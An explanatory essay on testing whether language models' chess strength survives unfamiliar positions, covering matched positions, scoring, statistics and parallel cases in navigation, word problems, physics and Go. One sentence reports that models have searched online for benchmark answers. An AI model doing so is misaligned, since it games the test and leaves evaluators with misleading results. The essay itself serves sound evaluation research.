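The test should match positions on both their score and their number of good moves, because a level position may have only one move that keeps it level. Regan and Haworth found that players make larger errors when one side is ahead, which is a reason to match the scores. The more good moves a position has, the more easily a player can find one without understanding the position.

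The three classes in the study by Pleiss and colleagues differed on nearly all of this. Each side had about 39 pawns' worth of material in the openings and about 25 on the random boards. The openings averaged 26 legal moves, with a standard deviation of 4, and the random boards averaged 20, with a standard deviation of 19.

A rare position can look entirely normal, as does the one after 5.Be2, which was rare before the match. Pleiss and colleagues argue that nobody can construct positions that are both rare and structurally indistinguishable from common ones, because an unusual structure is part of what puts a position outside the record of human games. This is true of their random boards but too strong as a general claim. They also suggest a future test using rare but reachable positions, matched on material and legal moves.

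The closer an unfamiliar position is to a familiar one, the more patterns a model can reuse. A matched test can therefore detect reliance on memorised lines, but it gives little evidence of how well the model plays in strange positions. A tester who wants to measure both should run a separate group of strange positions and not average the two results.

Pleiss and colleagues partly corrected for difficulty by dividing each model's loss on legal moves by the loss of a random mover in the same class. In the openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as the random mover. This adjusts for how much a careless move loses, but not for how hard a good move is to find. If the opponent has just captured a queen and the player can recapture, a random move is usually disastrous, but even a beginner would find the right one.

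### Score legality and move quality separately

For each group of positions, the tester should report the share of answers that contain a legal move and the average loss of the legal moves. The tester can also report a combined score with a fixed penalty for illegal moves, but it shouldn't be the only figure, because the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

Answers without a readable move need their own category. In the three-class experiment they made up 14.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers, mostly because of the length limit, and less than 1% of every other model's.

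Leaving out illegal moves creates a selection problem. If a model gives legal moves mainly in the easier unfamiliar positions, its measured average loss on unfamiliar positions will be too low. With sibling pairs, the tester can compare only the pairs in which the model gave a legal move in both positions, and report how many pairs that excludes.

The engine used as the judge also has to assess both groups of positions to the same standard. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros and colleagues set Stockfish to search to a fixed depth of 20 plies instead of for a fixed time, because starting positions and endgames may take different amounts of time to analyse equally well.

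### Choose between centipawns and winning chances

Centipawn loss treats a lost pawn as equally serious in a level game and in one that a player is winning easily. Loss in winning chances doesn't. Lichess converts an evaluation to a winning percentage with a formula fitted to real games, which simplifies to

winning chances = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

The two measures can rank the same pair of mistakes in opposite orders:

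| Mistake | Evaluation before | Evaluation after | Centipawn loss | Winning chances before | Winning chances after | Loss in winning chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a level position | 0 | −150 | 150 | 50.0% | 36.5% | 13.5 points |
| In a winning position | +900 | +600 | 300 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 6.4 points |

The mistake in the winning position is twice as bad as the other mistake when measured in centipawns, but about half as bad when measured in winning chances. If a model made the other mistake in its openings and the winning-position mistake out of book, its play would appear to get much worse in centipawns but improve in winning chances.

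Pleiss and colleagues prefer centipawns to winning chances because winning chances barely change in positions that are already decided, which hides the difference between a slightly inferior move and a blunder. Their objection is fair for their random boards, many of which are lopsided. It is better to use positions that are close to level, where the two measures mostly agree, and to report both. The tester should choose the main measure before seeing results, since the reference-player correction can also work on one scale and fail on the other.

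The test should also name the curve it uses to convert engine evaluations into winning chances. A user asking *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* noticed that a one-pawn advantage means a 59% chance on Lichess's curve, while Stockfish's documentation gives it a 50% chance of winning, with almost every other game drawn. Counting a draw as half a point, Stockfish's figure is an expected score of about 75%. Lichess's curve is probably the better guide for a model whose mistakes are about as large as a human's.

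### Vary the input, the reasoning and the help

A reference engine reads the board directly, so comparing a model with it can't correct for the model's trouble with notation. The tester should give the model each position in at least two formats, such as a FEN string and a plain-English list of pieces. If a position was reached by real moves, the tester can also give it as a move list.

Move lists and FEN strings also give a model different things to remember. The same drop in both formats would be better evidence of lost recall than a drop in either alone. The tester can also ask the model where certain pieces stand, in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't help it choose its move.

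Reasoning affects chess play so much that the tester should use both a low and a high reasoning setting. The tester should also allow the model enough tokens to finish its answers, and record how many it used. The reference engine should search the same number of positions for every move. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, advises testers to report the reasoning setting with the results and to record which company served the model, since providers can run the same model with different capabilities.

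One version of the test should list the legal moves in the prompt. A model that plays well only with the list can judge moves but has trouble generating legal ones. The test should also keep a version without the list, because the list is a hint, especially in check, when there may be only two or three legal moves.

Three formats, two reasoning settings and two versions of the prompt make 12 combinations. With 500 pairs of positions, that is 12,000 answers before any repeats. Reasoning models can use thousands of tokens on each position, so the full set would be too expensive for most testers. They should run one combination on every pair as the main test and the others on a random subset of the pairs.

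The tester should develop the prompt on positions that are not in the test, half of them familiar and half unfamiliar. A prompt tuned only on openings might work better on openings than on unfamiliar positions, and that alone could produce a drop in performance. The International Network describes tuning and reporting results on the same items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

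### Block tools and use fresh positions

A model that can run programs could call Stockfish, or use a library such as python-chess to list its legal moves. Switching these tools off is more reliable than forbidding them in the prompt. The International Network reports that models have searched online for benchmark answers, and recommends disabling internet access where a task doesn't need it. When testing a complete product with its tools, the tester should record every tool call. The result then measures the model and its tools together, as Queen's rating measures a language model joined to a chess network.

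The test positions also have to be new. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether models with only the first stage of training could write out benchmark questions that weren't in their prompts. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark along with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The positions from the three-class experiment are public, so later models may have trained on them.

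Chess has an advantage here because a program can generate a new set of positions for every round of testing. The tester can publish the program in advance and the positions afterwards. They also need to check the database counts on the day of the test, since a rare move can become popular.

### Use enough positions

GPT-5's losses on the 500 random boards, at moderate reasoning, had a standard deviation of 428 centipawns. The standard error of the average, which describes how much it would vary from one random sample of boards to another, is

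428 / √500 ≈ 19

GPT-5's average loss of 299 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 261 to 336.

When planning a test, statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The smallest effect that meets both conditions is about 2.8 standard errors. If two players each play a different set of 500 positions, and each player's results have a standard deviation of 428 centipawns, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 27 centipawns. Their true averages would then have to differ by about 76 centipawns for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

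Giving both players the same positions helps, because a position that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Subtracting their losses position by position removes the shared difficulty. If *r* is the correlation between their losses, the standard error of the difference is

428 × √(2 × (1 − *r*) / number of positions)

| Design | Standard error, 500 positions | Smallest detectable difference | Positions needed to detect 20 centipawns |
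|---|---|---|---|
| Different positions for each player | 27 | 76 | 7,190 per player |
| Same positions, *r* = 0.5 | 19 | 54 | 3,590 |
| Same positions, *r* = 0.8 | 12 | 34 | 1,440 |

In the full test, the tester records four losses for each pair of positions, one for the model and one for the reference player in both the familiar and the unfamiliar position. The tester applies the correction to each pair, averages the results, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error. A small trial run will show the standard deviation, which should be well below 428 for matched, ordinary positions, since GPT-5's losses in the openings had a standard deviation of 47.

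Small effects still take a lot of data to detect. A skilled human's R outside familiar openings is around 1.2, which would mean a rise from, say, 20 centipawns to 24. With a standard deviation of 47 and a correlation of 0.5, detecting that rise would take about 1,100 positions of each kind, before allowing for a reference player.

Collecting several answers to each position also improves precision, because a language model may choose a different move each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where taking ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. The tester must first average the answers to each position, because counting ten answers to one position as ten positions would make the result look far more certain than it is. Miller also advises against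 making the model's output less random to reduce the number of repeats needed, because this can change its average score.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between a model's repeated answers usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. On a programming benchmark of 164 problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduced the difference needed for a statistically significant result from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

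Positions from the same opening aren't independent, because a model that knows the Ruy López will tend to do well in all the positions that arise from it. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. The 500 openings in the three-class experiment all come from one tree of moves, so the experiment's error bars are probably too narrow. A tester should treat each opening as a cluster, because 50 pairs from each of ten openings give less information than one pair from each of 500.

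Small subgroups need a different method for calculating error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that the usual error bars tend to be far too small with fewer than a few hundred items, which would apply to the 17 positions in the middle class where the king is in check. Rare events have the same problem. GPT-5 made no illegal moves in 500 positions, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

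Software can do most of these calculations, and *evalci* (2026) describes a library for paired comparisons, clusters and sample sizes. Planning tools need some care, though, because a common shortcut gives half the required sample size when two models are close (Kotawala, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*).

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. An out-of-book test is meant to measure accuracy on the wider range, so its error bars must reflect the choice of positions as well as the variation between answers.

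### Test the test

Before using the procedure on a language model, the tester should try it on players whose memory is known. A chess engine should show a corrected drop near zero without an opening book and a clear drop with a Polyglot book. The tester can check the size of the second drop by comparing the engine's opening moves with and without the book. If the procedure fails on these players, it can't be trusted on a model whose memory nobody can inspect.

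*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses similar checks for a different purpose, including a comparison between two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. It also sets limits in advance for calling two results equivalent. An out-of-book test needs such a limit because failing to detect a drop doesn't show that there is none. If the tester decides beforehand that a drop under 15 centipawns is negligible, they can conclude that the drop is negligible only if its entire confidence interval lies below 15.

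Before running the model, the tester should write down the thresholds, the reference player, the main measure, the main combination of settings and the planned analysis. The International Network considers such preregistration best practice. It matters here because trying four thresholds, two measures and 12 combinations gives 96 chances to find an interesting result by accident.

### Interpret the pattern of results

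Each pattern supports one reading better than the others but leaves at least one rival open.

| Result | Reading it supports | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model's loss rises about as much as the reference player's | The unfamiliar positions are harder, and memory matters little | The model reuses patterns from similar positions |
| The model's loss rises much more, in every format | Recall accounted for part of its strength in the openings | The positions are hard in a way that affects the model but not the reference player |
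| The corrected drop appears with FEN but not with plain English | The model has trouble reading unusual FEN strings | The English version leads it to reason for longer |
| Illegal moves increase, but the legal moves stay good | The model loses track of the board or the rules | It answers legally only in the easier positions |
| The corrected drop disappears when the prompt lists the legal moves | The model has trouble generating legal moves | The list makes good moves easier to find |
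| The corrected drop shrinks with more reasoning | Calculation can replace recall | Longer working helps the model recall similar positions |
| The drop appears in centipawns but not in winning chances | The extra errors come mostly in games already decided | The winning-chances curve hides real mistakes |
| The drop appears at only one familiarity threshold | The result is probably chance | The threshold happens to match a real boundary in the training data |
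| The confidence interval lies below the limit set in advance | The model's strength doesn't depend on the tested openings being familiar | The "unfamiliar" positions were in its training data |

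## Can the same kind of test be used outside chess?

An out-of-book test can work in any domain where a tester can separate familiar cases from unfamiliar ones and mark the answers to both. Chess makes this easy because it has exact rules, engines that can evaluate every move, databases for estimating familiarity and a vast supply of new positions. Most other domains lack at least one of these.

| Domain | Exact rules | Judge | Record of what is familiar | New cases |
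|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street navigation | Yes | A program that checks each turn against a map | Complete, if the testers train the model themselves | About 21 million pairs of start and destination in Manhattan alone |
| School mathematics | Exact arithmetic, but loose wording | A known final answer | The original questions are public, but how often a model saw them is unknown | Unlimited, from templates |
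| Physics calculations | Yes, once the conventions are stated | An expert's answer, which may be wrong | Published papers | Each one takes an expert's time |
| Go | Yes | The result of the game | The program's training games | Unlimited |
| Open problems in mathematics | Yes | Software that checks complete formal proofs | No solution exists, but related work does | Few, and each works only once |

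The test most needs a reliable way to mark answers. A tester who has no record of what is familiar to the system can still write new problems, but without reliable marking there are no results to compare. This requirement rules out a lot of everyday work, such as business planning, where experts may never agree on the right answer.

### Detours on a taxi route

Forcing a driver off a planned route is much like forcing a chess player out of book. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on journeys through Manhattan without showing them a map. Each journey was a line of text giving the start, the destination and a list of compass directions.

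One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. When asked for routes between new pairs of places, each gave directions that a taxi could follow in at least 96% of cases.

The researchers then overrode some of the turns. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

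| Training journeys | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. If the test routes were about as long, at most a third of them would have had a detour at the 1% setting. About a third failed, so a single unexpected turn was apparently enough to make most of the routes with a detour fail.

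The random-walk network probably did better mainly because its training included examples of what to do after a wrong turn. It also had the most training data, but the network trained on varied shortest routes, which was the same size and had 31 million journeys to learn from, did no better than the smaller network with 2.9 million. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced it off course, while one trained on artificial games did almost as well as before.

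The researchers concluded that none of the networks had recovered the street map. The map they drew from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same random-walk network and disagreed. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. When they edited that activity to change the taxi's location, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location. On long, unusual journeys, the signal for the current location grew weak, and the network sometimes chose a turn that would have been legal at a different intersection. Strengthening the correct signal raised the network's success on a hard version of the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

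Losing its place therefore explains some of the network's failures, though more than a quarter of the journeys still failed. Walker and Lyons saw something similar in chess, where networks lost track of the board during games of random moves. The network trained on shortest routes did have a poor map, since the same method could reliably locate the taxi at only 12.7% of intersections. Two networks can fail the same test for different reasons, and their routes alone don't show which reason applies.

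Difficulty is a problem here too. In the journeys used to draw the map, the start and destination were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in the random-walk training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) left out test journeys that required planning further ahead than the training data did. Detours also lengthen the remaining journey. A fairer comparison would start the network on a fresh journey from the point where the detour left it, with the same destination, and check whether it does better without the detour in its history.

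### New numbers in old problems

A tester can also keep a familiar problem and change its details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) with GSM8K, a public set of school word problems that many language models had probably seen in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models.

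| Model | Original 100 problems | New versions | New versions with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested language models on grade-school maths problems from a public benchmark, with the names and numbers changed. Most models did worse on the new versions, though the scores of the strongest hardly changed. The paper suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

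Critics first objected that the drops might be due to chance. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92%, so even Gemma2-9b's drop is at the edge of what chance could produce. The new problems were also harder. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov examined a template that had 62 toys in the original problem and between 100 and 500 in the new versions. They estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower the chance that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, would get all the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point fall is most of the 5.9-point drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues measured for the model, although the estimate comes from a single template.

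Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models with a better analysis that compared each new version with its original problem. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions had larger numbers overall, and allowing for this removed the significance for four of the eight. For two models, including Gemma2-9b, the researchers could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. The effect was therefore real for a few small models, but it didn't support a general conclusion about language models.

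The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a repeat of this part of the test in March 2026. Apple had not released the problems, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses meant to be irrelevant. They then had GPT-5.5 pick out those that couldn't reasonably affect the answer, which left 117 of 945. On the full set, the models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117, they fell by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance. This was true even of GPT-4o, which was in the original study, so the smaller drop can't be due to newer models. Most of the 945 clauses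 were ambiguous enough that a careful reader might have used them.

Using a language model as the judge is a weakness of this repeat. GPT-5.5 may have removed the very clauses that mislead language models, because they misled it too. The drop was still close to zero when a second model kept about three times as many clauses, which eases the concern somewhat, but people should judge the clauses before anyone treats the question as settled. The models also got the kiwi problem wrong, even though it isn't ambiguous.

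Changing the numbers in a word problem is like swapping the colours on a chessboard, but the new problem may not be equally difficult. A tester would have to match the number of digits and carries in each sum, or let the model use a calculator.

### Unpublished physics problems

If nobody has published the answer to a problem, a model can't have memorised it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from theoretical physicists. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, and a world expert could solve a typical one in a day or less. The researchers tested five systems, each a language model that could write and run programs, with and without web access.

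| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost a little over $2 each. Its 98% score, from one attempt at each of 50 problems, has a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to nearly 100%.

Most of the problems used known methods to reach new answers. Many of the contributors took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem moves a published calculation from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is like playing a standard opening move in a position where it doesn't fit. GPT-6 Astra adapted the formulas correctly.

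Memory still helped the models. Several problems depend on formulas or notation from particular papers, yet losing web access made little difference to most of the models. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. The models therefore combined remembered methods with new calculation, and the score doesn't separate the two. A tester could separate them by giving the models both the published and altered versions of each calculation. A model that relied on recall would do well on the published version and fail on the altered one.

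The test also shows that grading can go wrong when the judge is no better than the system being tested. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, then found that the experts had made the errors. Chess avoids this problem because engines are much stronger than the models they judge. Chandra and colleagues also couldn't rule out leaks, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

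### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Testing a system on randomly chosen new positions shows how well it does on average but can miss a rare and serious weakness that an opponent trained to win by any means will look for.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The trained programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although they played badly by ordinary standards. They won mainly by letting KataGo build a ring-shaped group and then capturing it. Human experts learned to beat KataGo in the same way, and the method also worked against other top programs.

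In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developer had added such positions to its training. The defended program never lost to the original opponent, but with more training that opponent won 92% of its games, using a slight variation on the old method. A second opponent won 91% with a different trick.
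- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, a newly trained opponent still won 81% of its games, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.
- **A different kind of network.** It lost to ring attacks too.

Letting the program search further helped, but didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to learn to handle positions its own play avoids. This fits the taxi results, in which the network trained only on efficient routes couldn't recover from a wrong turn.

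KataGo's losses show that a system can be superhuman in almost every new position it meets and still fail badly in a few that an amateur would handle. They aren't evidence that it was reciting, because it doesn't depend on a memorised book. The losses also raise a doubt about using engines as judges, since several top Go programs share the weakness and a tester who used one to mark another's moves might not notice the mistakes.

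### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI systems also solved famous open problems in mathematics that had no existing solution to recall. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). On November 20 he released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

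The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct because the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and several independent checking programs accept it. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 parts of the code passed his checks.

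This result is out-of-book in a stronger sense than a good move in a new chess position, because people had searched for the answer for more than 160 years without finding it. The general claim that language models fail beyond their training data is wrong if it covers results like this.

Known methods could still have helped, as they did in the physics problems. An earlier result suggests that Claude can do more than recombine them. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a longstanding result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American, in *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, that the problem needed a new idea and that the paper seemed to contain one. Claude had human help with the November proof. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*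 (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

### Why a system might prove theorems and misplay an odd chess position

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 broke the rules on most of the random boards that Pleiss and colleagues gave it. The contrast with the Riemann proof is partly because GPT-5 is older than the systems that solved the open problems. But for several reasons, a single system could plausibly solve open problems and still break the rules on random boards.

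Developers probably put much more effort into mathematics than into unusual chess positions. Software can mark mathematical answers automatically, which makes them useful for training, and the skill has obvious uses. Engines could mark moves in unusual positions just as easily, but few developers have a reason to train for that. Training clearly makes a difference, since the small chess network built by Mészáros and colleagues usually followed the rules even in positions unlike any in its training data.

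The systems also had very different amounts of time. *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude's August result took a day and a half, with about 60 copies of the model working together and producing 31 million tokens of output. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on a random board at its moderate setting, so the mathematical result took about 1,800 times as many tokens.

Checking tools change what counts as a failure. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can try again any number of times. The finished proof doesn't show the wrong attempts, even if there were thousands. In the chess experiment, the model had no tools and only one attempt. A model allowed to check its moves with a simple program would make hardly any illegal ones.

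People hear mostly about the problems that AI solves. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that the August result came out of a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. That failure became public because it produced something useful, which most failures don't. A list of solved problems shows what a system can do at its best, but it doesn't give a success rate, whereas the 500 random boards and the 50 physics problems do. The Go results are biased in the opposite direction, because the trained opponents look for the program's worst positions.

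### What carries over from one domain to another

One verified success refutes the claim that language models can never do something new, but it is weak evidence of how often the same model will succeed on other problems, and weaker evidence of how it will do in another field. A failure on odd chessboards is equally limited as evidence, and someone who had used GPT-5's illegal moves to predict progress in mathematics would have been badly wrong.

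The size of a drop can't be compared across domains either. A rise of 50 centipawns, a fall of 30 percentage points in valid routes and a fall of eight points on word problems have no common scale, and each depends on how strange the tester made the new cases.

An explanation of a chess result is more likely to apply outside chess than the score itself, provided that the systems are alike. The chess networks and the taxi network both lost track of the current state after strange sequences of moves. It is reasonable to expect a similar network to have the same trouble tracking the state of a computer program or a warehouse through an unusual series of changes. The prediction is weaker for a large reasoning model, which can write down the current state as it goes.

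To find out whether chess results predict results in other domains, researchers would have to test the same models, with the same reasoning settings and tools, on matched familiar and unfamiliar problems in each domain. If the models with the largest corrected drops in chess also had the largest drops in physics and navigation, a cheap chess test could stand in for more expensive tests. None of the studies described here makes that comparison. They use different models in each domain, and most have no reference player.
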